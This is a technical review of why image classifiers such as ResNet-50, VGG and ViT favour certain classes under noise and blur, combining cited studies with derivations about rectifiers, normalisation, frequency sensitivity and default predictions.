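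Depth alone also changes the ranking. The two networks have the same basic design and training data, but velvet drops from 19 categories to 10 in ResNet152 and ranks below shower curtain.

Textures can also make a network very confident. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) used computer-generated textures and found more than 25,000 images that received an object label with over 96 percent confidence. When Hechtlinger and colleagues gave Inception-v4 eleven of Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings, it classified seven of them as coil, ant, poncho, spider web or rapeseed with a probability above 0.5. All of these classes except rapeseed are also among ResNet50's common predictions for texture photographs.

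### Averaging noise to find a template

Noise can also help reveal what a network associates with each class. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) used classification images, a method from the study of human vision. They gave a network a million noise images, grouped them by predicted class, and averaged the images in each group.

The average of all the noise is a flat grey. But suppose the network scores a class by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, so that the score of a noise image $x$ is $w \cdot x$. The images that reach a high score will, by chance, tend to be brighter where the weights are positive and darker where they are negative. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and independent pixels, the average of all images with the score $t$ is

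$$E[x \mid w \cdot x = t] = \frac{t}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which is a copy of the weights multiplied by a constant. Everything unrelated to the score cancels out. A deep network does not score pixels this simply, so its averages give only a rough approximation of what it responds to.

The method worked well for a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits, and their shapes began to appear after about 10,000 noise images. The network classified most of the noise as "8". Borji and Lin suggest that this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits.

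The network classified all of the averages correctly when given them as input, except the average for "8", which it labelled "2". This points to a limitation of averaging as a way to study favoured classes. If most noise images get the same label, their average is close to the average of all noise, which is nearly blank. The shared feature that leads the network to label them "8" may lie in their grain, which averaging removes.

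Textures cause a similar problem. A network can recognise the weave of a cloth anywhere in a picture, so the matching patches of noise will be in different places in different images and blur together in the average. Borji and Lin found that the averages for CIFAR-10 did not look like their classes, which they attribute to the objects being less consistently aligned than handwritten digits. The averages still carried some information, since matching test photographs to the most similar average gave the right class 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

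They also tried ImageNet networks, using a million colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. These images were not white noise but random mixtures of small wave patterns, with strengths based on those in CIFAR-10 photographs. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, a very compact network, each put all one million images into a single class. DenseNet201 used two classes, a version of VGG-19 used six, and ResNet152 used 436. Borji and Lin do not name the winning classes, and the networks had learned from much larger images, so the result says little about texture. It does show that with identical inputs, the degree of concentration can vary enormously between networks. (ResNet152 may still have put most of the images into a few of its 436 classes.)

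### How far "texture-like" holds

A list of texture classes made before seeing the predictions is a fairer check, because it is easy to call a class texture-like once you know that classifiers often predict it. Andrearczyk and Whelan (2016), in *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification*, needed a small set of texture classes for training and picked 28 ImageNet classes by eye. Their list includes velvet, wool, shower curtain, honeycomb and window screen, the classes that recur most clearly in predictions for texture photographs.

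The list matches the predictions for pure noise less well. It includes window screen, one of the four top classes, but not the other three, chain mail, prayer rug and doormat. It includes four of the 13 classes predicted for at least one noise image: window screen, chain, dishrag and sandbar. That is still much more than chance, since 28 randomly chosen classes would include fewer than one of the 13 on average. The list is also incomplete, and many people would have added chain mail.

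Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, tested which classes a model can recognise by texture, without relying on human judgment. They took two small patches from each ImageNet picture and generated a new image that kept the local texture but not the shape of the object. A ResNet-50 classified only 9.3 percent of these images correctly, but it was right more than half the time for 15 classes, including window screen and rapeseed. Yet ResNet50 never predicted rapeseed for pure noise. Being recognisable by texture is therefore not enough to make a class a frequent prediction for noise, presumably because the texture also has to resemble the noise.

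None of these studies counts how often a network predicts each of the 1,000 classes on noisy or blurred photographs. For very strong Gaussian noise, the classes that networks predict most often on pure static are a reasonable guess, because less of the photograph remains visible as the noise increases. Those classes are a poor guide to blur, which erases the mesh of a window screen and the rings of chain mail. On blurred photographs, networks seem more likely to predict smooth classes such as velvet or shower curtain, but that is speculation.

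Most favourites under pure Gaussian noise can fairly be described as "texture-like", but that does not predict which class a network will choose most often. BN-Inception's leading class was chain mail, VGG16's was doormat, and Inception-v4's was a bird. Any list of favoured classes applies only to a particular network and a particular kind of damage.

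## How can noise that averages to zero favour one class?

Gaussian noise brightens about as many pixels as it darkens, so its effects on a photograph's average brightness nearly cancel. They do not cancel in the logits, because a typical network contains many steps that treat positive and negative numbers differently. Noise can therefore favour one class, rather than only making the network less certain. The idealised calculation below traces noise through one such step, using numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see, not measured from a trained network.

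### One filter and one rectifier

Most of the networks described so far consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by fixed weights $w_i$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. If every pixel $x_i$ also carries independent noise $n_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

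$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + n_i) + b = \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big) + \sum_i w_i n_i$$

The bracket is the output for the clean image, which we call $a$. The noise term has mean zero, because every $n_i$ has mean zero, and its standard deviation is $s = \sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) uses the same rules for the mean and variance of a convolution. So far the noise has made the output more variable without changing its average.

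The next step is usually a rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Upward swings get through and downward swings are cut off, so the average rises. To find out by how much, write the filter's output as $a + sZ$, where $Z$ follows the standard bell curve. The output is positive when $Z > -a/s$, which has probability $\Phi(a/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The constant part therefore contributes $a\,\Phi(a/s)$. The random part contributes $s\,\varphi(a/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, because the integral of $z\,\varphi(z)$ from any point $t$ upwards equals $\varphi(t)$. Together,

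$$E[\max(0,\, a + sZ)] = a\,\Phi(a/s) + s\,\varphi(a/s)$$

The formula is well established. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) traces its use for neural networks to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton, and *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) derives it differently.

Take a filter with $a = -1$, which normally stays below zero, so that the rectifier outputs nothing:

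| Spread $s$ | Chance of a non-zero output | Mean output | Standard deviation of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | less than 1 in a million | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.76 | 1.41 |

A spread of 3 is plausible. Many ImageNet networks divide pixel values by about 0.23 before the first layer, which raises the standard deviation of the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C from 0.38 to about 1.7. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and if each were about 0.34 in size, $s$ would be about 3.

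### From one unit to the logit of a class

In ResNet-50, each number in the feature vector is an average over 49 positions in a 7-by-7 grid. Suppose the unit in the table belonged to the last of these layers and its outputs at the 49 positions were independent. Averaging would leave the mean at 0.76 but divide the standard deviation by 7, from 1.41 to about 0.20. This number in the feature vector would then be close to zero for clean images and between roughly 0.4 and 1.2 for most noisy ones, so the noise would add nearly the same amount each time, even though it differs from image to image.

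The 49 positions are not independent, because neighbouring positions cover many of the same pixels, and the overlap grows with depth. If they were equivalent to only ten independent positions, the standard deviation would be 0.45 instead of 0.20. The mean would still be 0.76, so the noise would push in the same direction but by a less predictable amount. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas that allow for such dependence, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. A deep network applies many rectifiers in a row, and the numbers no longer follow a bell curve after the first.

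Now let $v$ be the list of average increases for all the units in the feature vector. A noisy image has features of about $F + v$, so the logit of class $c$ becomes

$$z_c = w_c \cdot F + b_c + w_c \cdot v$$

The last term does not depend on the image. If noise raises each of 100 units by 0.76, and one class's weights on those units are 0.02 above the average for the other classes, that class's logit rises by about 1.5 relative to the others. This multiplies its probability relative to each of them by about 4.6. If the units vary independently, the rise differs between images by only about 0.04.

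The class that gains the most is the one whose weights line up best with $v$. Window screen is a plausible candidate, because its training photographs are full of fine lines and probably activate many of the units that respond to grain. But a class can gain the most without resembling noise. If the 1,000 values of $w_c \cdot v$ were random draws from a bell curve, the largest would typically be more than three standard deviations above the average. The derivation therefore explains why a network might favour one class, and why the favoured class differs between networks, but not why so many of the favoured classes are textures.

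The same unit also shows how noise destroys information. Suppose that a real detail in the photograph, such as an edge, raises $a$ from $-1$ to 2 at one of the 49 positions. This adds about 0.041 to the average over all positions in a clean image and 0.035 when $s = 3$. But at $s = 3$ the noise makes that average vary by about 0.20 from image to image, so the edge is effectively lost. The noise also raises the average by 0.76, about 19 times as much as the edge did in the clean image. Both readings of a collapse are therefore correct in this model, because noise hides the evidence for the real object and supplies evidence for another class.

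### Stored statistics

Many networks have a batch normalisation step between the filter and the rectifier. For each filter, it subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a scale and adds a constant, both learned in training. When the network is in use, the mean and standard deviation are stored values computed from the training images.

Heavy noise makes these values wrong. Imagine that the step normally produces $a = -1$ and $s = 0.2$, and that noise makes the filter's raw output 15 times as variable. The network still divides by the stored value, so $s$ becomes 3 and the unit starts to produce output everywhere. If it divided by the actual spread of the noisy outputs, $s$ would return to 0.2 and the unit would be silent again. (Re-estimating the statistics on degraded images does make many networks more accurate.)

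In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured how far the means and variances inside a ResNet-50 moved from their values on clean images when the network was given the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, averaging over all layers. The further they moved, the more mistakes the network made, and this relationship was stronger within a single family of corruptions, such as noise or blur. A straight line fitted to one corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within 1 to 2 percentage points on average, but was off by 5 to 15 points on the rest of its family.

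The statistics stored by batch normalisation can't be the whole cause. Schneider and colleagues also tested two kinds of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. On a scale where AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C is 100, these networks scored 72.0 and 72.4, only a little better than the usual version's 76.7. These scores don't show whether the errors fall on one class. The 2017 Tübingen experiment gives more direct evidence, because AlexNet and VGG-16 collapsed onto "bottle" and "dog" although neither uses batch normalisation.

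### Clipping

Clipping also affects upward and downward changes differently. A black pixel can't become darker, so noise can only brighten it. By the rectifier formula, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 raises the average value of a black pixel from 0 to about 0.15. The average for a white pixel falls from 1 to about 0.85, and the average for a mid-grey pixel stays at 0.5. Clipped noise therefore reduces the average contrast between black and white by about 30 percent.

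In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast of the pictures to 30 percent before adding uniform noise. When the noise has a width of 0.9, clipping reduces the contrast further, to about 17 percent on average. It also turns almost half the pixels pure black or pure white at random, a pattern unlike anything in ordinary photographs. Clipping may well influence which class a network favours at this noise level.

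Predictions can collapse onto one class even without clipping. AlexNet already classified over 90 percent of the images as "bottle" at a noise width of 0.35, which clips no pixels.

### Shared shifts in real networks

The derivation predicts that noise moves the feature vectors of different images in a common direction. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, looked for this shift in ViT-Base, a vision transformer. The formula above does not apply exactly to transformers, because they compare image patches with one another instead of relying on convolutions, and their rectifiers are usually smoothed.

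For each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the researchers compared the feature vector of the clean image with that of the same image under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 5. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. The average similarity was $-0.44$. It rose to 0.51 after they subtracted the same vector from every noisy image's features, and only to 0.64 after they also subtracted a vector specific to each image's true class. Most of the change in direction was therefore common to all images, as the derivation predicts.

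But the shared shift hardly affected the predictions. Subtracting an estimate of it only raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 57.0 to 57.7 percent. A network that is right 57 percent of the time on balanced classes can't be predicting only a few classes, so most of the shift must have changed all the logits by similar amounts. Adding $v$ favours a class only if $w_c \cdot v$ differs enough between classes, and it may not, even when $v$ is large.

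For low-contrast images, however, the same correction raised accuracy from 32.6 to 58.2 percent. Reducing contrast adds no noise, so a harmful shared shift can occur without it. This may help explain why the Tübingen networks also collapsed at low contrast. Murphy and colleagues also found that the average feature vectors for different kinds of noise resembled one another, as did those for different kinds of blur, which suggests that the direction of the shift depends on the type of damage.

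Other networks show a similar displacement. *Robust-GCD* (2026) tested DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images in 100 classes. A quarter of the images had Gaussian noise. For every noisy image in the classes examined, the most similar feature vector belonged to another noisy image. If noise made no difference, this would have happened about 25 percent of the time. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) tracks images through the layers of several models and finds that their features move further from the clean ones as corruption becomes more severe.

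These measurements support the claim that noise shifts features in a consistent direction. They do not show that rectifiers cause the shift, or that it points towards window screen or any other favoured class. To test where the shift points, researchers could calculate $w_c \cdot v$ for all 1,000 classes in a network that does collapse, and check whether the network predicts the class with the highest value.

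### Blur removes fine detail

Blur needs a separate account, because it adds no random variation for a rectifier to turn into a positive average. The spatial frequency $f$ of one of the wave patterns that make up an image is the number of times it repeats per pixel, so a pattern that repeats every ten pixels has a frequency of 0.1. Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of each pattern by

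$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The table gives the percentage that remains:

| Blur $\sigma$ | Repeats every 4 pixels | Every 10 pixels | Every 20 pixels | Every 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 29% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 pixels | under 0.01% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| 6 pixels | practically 0% | 0.1% | 17% | 75% |

Blur removes fine patterns, so the input to a unit that responds to fine detail varies less, and $s$ falls instead of rising. When $a = 0$, the formula gives a mean output of about $0.4s$, so a blur that cuts $s$ from 1 to 0.17 reduces the unit's mean output from 0.40 to 0.07.

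Blur removes fine detail from every image, so it could also produce a shared shift, in roughly the opposite direction to noise. Classes that a network recognises by fine detail would score lower relative to those it recognises by smooth surfaces or broad areas of colour. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that ResNet-152 became more certain again under strong blur, but they did not measure the logits, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

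### Frequencies that networks rely on

Noise and blur should matter most at the frequencies a network uses. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out that Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas natural images have most of their energy at low ones. Even moderate noise can therefore be stronger than the image at high frequencies, which carry fine detail.

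Yin and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's sensitivity to many frequencies by adding a wave pattern of one frequency at a time to every ImageNet validation image and recording the error rate. On a 224-by-224 image, each pattern typically changed a pixel by about 0.07, slightly less than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A normally trained network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies.

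They also trained and tested networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was still above 30 percent when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50 percent with only high frequencies, which people could barely see. Both ends of the spectrum contain useful information, although networks trained on filtered images may use it differently from networks trained on ordinary images.

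A network's response to a corruption depends on more than the corruption's frequencies. Yin and colleagues made random noise that matched the strength of the fog effect in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, at each frequency, and added it to CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting network did worse on fog than a normally trained one, with 46 percent accuracy instead of 74 percent at the highest severity. Fog looks different from random noise with the same frequencies because it has a structure that the noise lacks.

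In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used critical-band masking to compare networks with people. If noise at a certain frequency makes an object hard to recognise, the observer presumably relies on that frequency. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted pictures into the 16 categories of the Tübingen experiments. The pictures were greyscale, with contrast reduced to 20 percent to avoid clipping, and each noisy picture had Gaussian noise in only one of seven frequency bands. The researchers estimated how much noise in each band would reduce accuracy to 50 percent.

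People were sensitive mainly to noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image, or patterns that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels. This band is one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so networks are vulnerable to coarse and fine noise that hardly bothers people. This helps to explain why their accuracy falls so early. The study measured accuracy but not which wrong answers the networks gave, so it can't show whether noise in a particular band favours a particular class.

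A fixed shift in pixel values can greatly reduce accuracy. Networks normally receive pixel values adjusted for the mean and variance of ImageNet. When Subramanian and colleagues left out this adjustment, only 20 of the 76 networks classified more than half of the noise-free images correctly.

People are much better than networks at recognising blurred objects, even though a blur of 3 pixels leaves at most about 6 percent of any pattern in people's narrow band. They presumably switch to coarser detail when finer detail is missing. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise at a frequency and filtering that frequency out give different results in people, so the study's measurements should not be used to predict the effects of blur.

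The choice of test also matters for networks. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured which frequencies were strongest in adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. In ordinary networks, these were mostly high frequencies, whereas Subramanian and colleagues had found a sensitivity centred on low ones. Shao and colleagues then found that training networks to rely more on the human band made them more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though greater reliance on the band had accompanied greater robustness in networks trained to imitate brain activity. A correlation between frequency use and robustness is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other.

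Networks can rely on low frequencies even when they classify textures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. The networks relied mostly on a few low frequencies, although the finer patterns were better guides to the correct class. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10 percent. Mild fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced accuracy greatly, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 relied more evenly on low and high frequencies, and the study did not train networks on ImageNet, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to classes such as velvet or chain mail.

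The closest link between frequencies and a favoured class comes from Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they searched for a set of about 5 percent of the frequencies that was enough for a network to recognise the class. Only the window screen class met the strictest threshold they discuss, a success rate above 90 percent. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, recognised 66 percent of the complete window-screen images but 94 percent when the images contained only the selected frequencies.

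So a few frequencies are enough to make this network predict window screen, and the rest of the picture can make that prediction less likely. Gaussian noise contains every frequency, including those, so it could plausibly raise the logit of window screen. However, a success rate on window-screen images does not show how often the network would predict window screen for a teapot or a zebra reduced to the same frequencies. If it did so for most pictures, filtering would cause a collapse even without noise.

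## Is the favoured class a default answer or a response to evidence?

A network might predict "window screen" for a noisy image of a teapot because the noise resembles a mesh (the evidence account), or because window screen is what it predicts when it gets no usable signal (the default account). Menn and colleagues' "complementary class" is one version of the default account, but *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a better supported one. It found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one value that doesn't depend on the input.

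### The best answer without looking

That value is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

The optimal constant solution is the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when a network produces it for every input. If a classifier gives every image the same probabilities $p_c$, its average cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_c q_c \log p_c$, where $q_c$ is the fraction of training images in class $c$. This is smallest when $p_c = q_c$, so the optimal constant solution for a classifier is the class frequencies. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the average label.

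On ImageNet, the constant solution is almost uniform. The most common class would get a probability of 0.101 percent and the least common 0.057 percent. No class has more than 1,300 training images, and the full set is only 18,833 images short of 1,300 per class, so at least 812 classes have more than 1,200. The logits of those classes would differ by at most 0.08.

Kang and colleagues measured the distance between a classifier's predictions and the constant solution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the test images:

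$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_c p_{i,c} \log_2 \frac{p_{i,c}}{q_c}$$

It is zero when every prediction equals the class frequencies. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish its images from the training images. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it always could.

The experiments used eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. Predictions generally moved closer to the constant solution as the test set became more unfamiliar. But only the CIFAR-10 and face tests used artificial damage such as noise or blur. The ImageNet experiment used only 200 classes and tested a ResNet50 on sketches and artistic renditions, so the trend does not directly show what heavy noise does to a classifier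 with 1,000 classes.

### How a nearly flat default can produce a collapse

If all $K$ classes are equally common, then $q_c = 1/K$ and the distance simplifies to

$$D = \log_2 K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H_i$$

This distance is the maximum entropy minus the average per-image entropy. So for balanced classes, moving towards the constant solution just means becoming more uncertain. The distance does not depend on which class leads, so it would be equally small whether the class that narrowly led varied between images or was always the same.

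A network can therefore drift towards the constant solution and still predict the same class for every image, because tiny errors in its constants are enough to put that class ahead.

However, a tiny lead matters only once the signal from the image has almost disappeared. Suppose that damage multiplies the feature vector by a factor $k$ without changing its direction:

$$z_c = k\,(w_c \cdot F) + b_c$$

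Suppose also that the features of a clean teapot put "teapot" 10 ahead of every other class, and that the constant for "window screen" is 0.1 higher than the rest. At $k = 0.1$, "teapot" still leads "window screen" by 0.9, so the network classifies the image correctly, although its confidence is below 0.3 percent. "Window screen" wins only when $k$ falls below 0.01, and by then every class has a probability of about 0.1 percent.

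Real networks lose accuracy without becoming nearly this uncertain, so damage to the image must also change the direction of the feature vector. The default account also implies that a collapsed ImageNet classifier would have almost no confidence in its answer, unless its constants favour one class much more than the training frequencies justify.

In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, the default answer had a large lead. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without seeing the image, the expected reward for naming any class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so abstaining is better by 3.5 points. As they added noise to pictures of cars, the network abstained more and more often. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the correct answer in training,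 almost never abstained. Noise can therefore push a network towards a default answer, at least when that answer has a lead this large. No ImageNet class has a comparable advantage in the training frequencies.

### Shrinking features

According to Kang and colleagues, the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the constants that remain happen to produce the optimal constant solution.

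The researchers measured the signal in each layer as the norm, or length, of the product of the layer's weights and its input. In later layers, this norm fell as they rotated MNIST digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 images. The weights of a trained layer respond strongly to only a few directions, and the unfamiliar images had less of their signal in those directions. The ImageNet network showed the same pattern on sketches and renditions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the pattern appeared with batch normalisation, with another kind of normalisation and with none.

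To test the role of the network's constants, researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero and calculated what the network would then predict. The prediction was close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. The drift is also hard to explain just by outputs shrinking, because networks that predicted a number and its uncertainty gave larger uncertainties for unfamiliar inputs.

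Earlier work had found that unfamiliar images produce feature vectors with smaller norms. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), feature norms grew much more during training for classes in the training set than for unknown classes. This makes sense, because a longer feature vector widens the gaps between logits, which reduces the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly.

### The theory and its assumptions

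Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. It has rectifiers but no constants, and it sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$:

$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1} \cdots \sigma(W_1 x))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rectifier. The analysis assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. If the network fits all its training examples by a clear margin, and there are enough of them, the features of inputs from the training distribution must have a large norm on average.

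Earlier theoretical work showed that gradient flow favours solutions with small weights, which in deep, wide networks pushes each layer's matrix towards rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form $W = u v^\top$, so $Wx = u\,(v \cdot x)$, and only the part of $x$ along $v$ affects the layer's output. Kang and colleagues prove that if an input has little signal along this direction at even one layer, the final output will be small.

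They then add a constant $b$ to the last layer and show that training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If 51 of 100 such examples are labelled $+1$ and 49 are labelled $-1$, the sum is 2, so $b$ is slightly positive. Once the rest of the output is smaller than $b$, the network predicts $+1$ for every input, even though the two classes are almost balanced.

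The proofs do not cover an ImageNet network, because it has 1,000 classes, constants in many layers and usually some form of normalisation. They show what happens if the right signal is missing, but not that noisy images lack it. Kang and colleagues suggest that such images usually will lack it, because training never optimises the network for them.

### A default away from zero

A network can have a default answer even if its features don't shrink to zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather around a single point $F^*$. They attribute this to training. Before training, a network maps almost all images to nearly the same point. Each training step moves the features of the training images away from that point, and moves the features of other images only to the extent that the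 network responds to them as it does to the training images. The features of very unfamiliar images therefore stay close to where they started.

If that is right, the default logits are $w_c \cdot F^* + b_c$, and one class could lead by several points instead of a fraction of one. The network could then be confident in its default, which would resolve the problem of the tiny lead.

Huang and colleagues estimated $F^*$ by averaging the features of uniform-noise images. If noise images gather around a point where the "window screen" class has a high logit, it is hard to tell whether that class is the network's default answer or its response to noise. The distinction makes sense only if other kinds of damage lead to the same point. Huang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-C and could detect corrupted images more reliably as severity increased, which is consistent with the features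 moving towards $F^*$. However, later measurements by Murphy and colleagues suggest that where the features end up depends on the type of damage.

### Noise that looks like wrinkles

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to their rule, one of which involves adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits. The perturbations increased the feature norm in every layer and moved predictions away from the constant solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that searching for such perturbations pushes the image towards directions to which the weights respond strongly. An unfamiliar input therefore doesn't lead to the default prediction if it happens to match the weights.

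The other exception is more relevant to noise and blur. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the faces lowered the feature norm and moved the predictions towards the constant solution. Adding impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, raised the norm and moved the predictions further from the constant solution. The network estimated higher ages as the noise got stronger.

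They are not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it would treat noise, but not blur, as evidence of old age, much as a classifier might treat noise as evidence of chain mail. This explanation also fits the rectifier derivation, in which noise raises the average output of many units and blur lowers it. But this is one network with one task, and nobody checked whether the same units responded to noise and to wrinkles. Still, the steady rise in predicted age is hard to reconcile with a pure default, which would have pulled the estimates towards the average age in the training data.

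### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network as confident as you like in some class. This theorem seems to contradict the default account.

The proof is short. As long as none of the rectifiers switches on or off, the whole network is just a weighted sum plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are

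$$z_c(x) = v_c \cdot x + a_c$$

Now multiply $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight path can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the path eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, the gap between any two classes is

$$z_k - z_c = \alpha\,(v_k - v_c) \cdot x + (a_k - a_c)$$

The score of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so that class's probability approaches 1. This requires only that no two classes have identical weights $v_c$ within a region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a normally trained network. The constants $a_c$ become irrelevant, whereas in Kang and colleagues' account they determine the predicted class.

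Images can't be scaled that far, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A mid-grey picture becomes pure white at $\alpha = 2$. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they had to multiply images of uniform noise by a median factor of 8.1 to reach 99.9 percent confidence. They then clipped the values at 1, and 99.9 percent of the images still received over 95 percent confidence. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 percent of the values to 1, which leaves a mostly white picture with dark and coloured specks. High confidence on such pictures is weak evidence about ordinary noise.

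Their test with valid noise images is more informative. They took uniform noise and photographs with shuffled pixels, blurred both slightly, and stretched the contrast to the full range. The table compares the average confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, with what the constant solution would give:

| Training data | Clean test images | Smoothed noise | Constant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
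| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | about 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on clean images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but it stayed far above the default level. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell by only 12 points. The test used small images of pure noise rather than damaged photographs, but it shows that a network can be confident about valid noise images without extreme scaling.

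*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the two results hold under different conditions. It gives three reasons why predictions might settle on a constant: softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, normalisation limits the size of the features, and distant inputs in high dimensions leave little except the network's constants. The softmax reason is weak, because softmax still allows probabilities to approach 1, and Hein and colleagues' theorem already includes softmax. The other two reasons are more plausible, but Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in networks without normalisation.

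### Newer measurements of feature norms

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that, in a range of ImageNet models, photographs of unfamiliar objects often have larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs. This suggests that unfamiliarity itself does not shrink the features. The unfamiliar photographs came from NINCO, a collection that contains none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Synthetic images such as noise or a single colour tended to have small norms. Müller and Hein explain that images with little variation in colour produce weak activations throughout the network.

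So features seem to shrink when an image contains little that the network responds to, not whenever the image is unfamiliar. This is good evidence that networks give a default answer on blank images, and perhaps on noise. But in several of the models, feature norms varied strongly between ImageNet classes even on undamaged photographs, so a small norm may only mean that the image resembles a class with small norms.

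A small feature norm is also compatible with the evidence account. For example, the features of a clean photograph might add 10 to the logit for "teapot". Noise might reduce that contribution to 1 but add 3 to the logit for "window screen". The feature vector may well be shorter than before, but the classifier would favour "window screen" because of the 3 added by the noise.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a single rule covers both noise and blur. Across 444 pet photographs, one measure of the combined strength of background signals fell under noise and rose under blur, the reverse of what happened to the overall norm in the face network. The two measures are different, but the contrast shows that a result about the size of a network's signals may not carry over from one measure to another.

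### Newer measurements of confidence

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced NINCO in *In or Out?*, along with 17 sets of simple synthetic images. For each network, they chose a confidence threshold that 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images exceeded, then counted how many synthetic images exceeded it. For a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, no black, white, grey or single-colour images exceeded the threshold, and at most 2.2 percent of smooth-noise images did.

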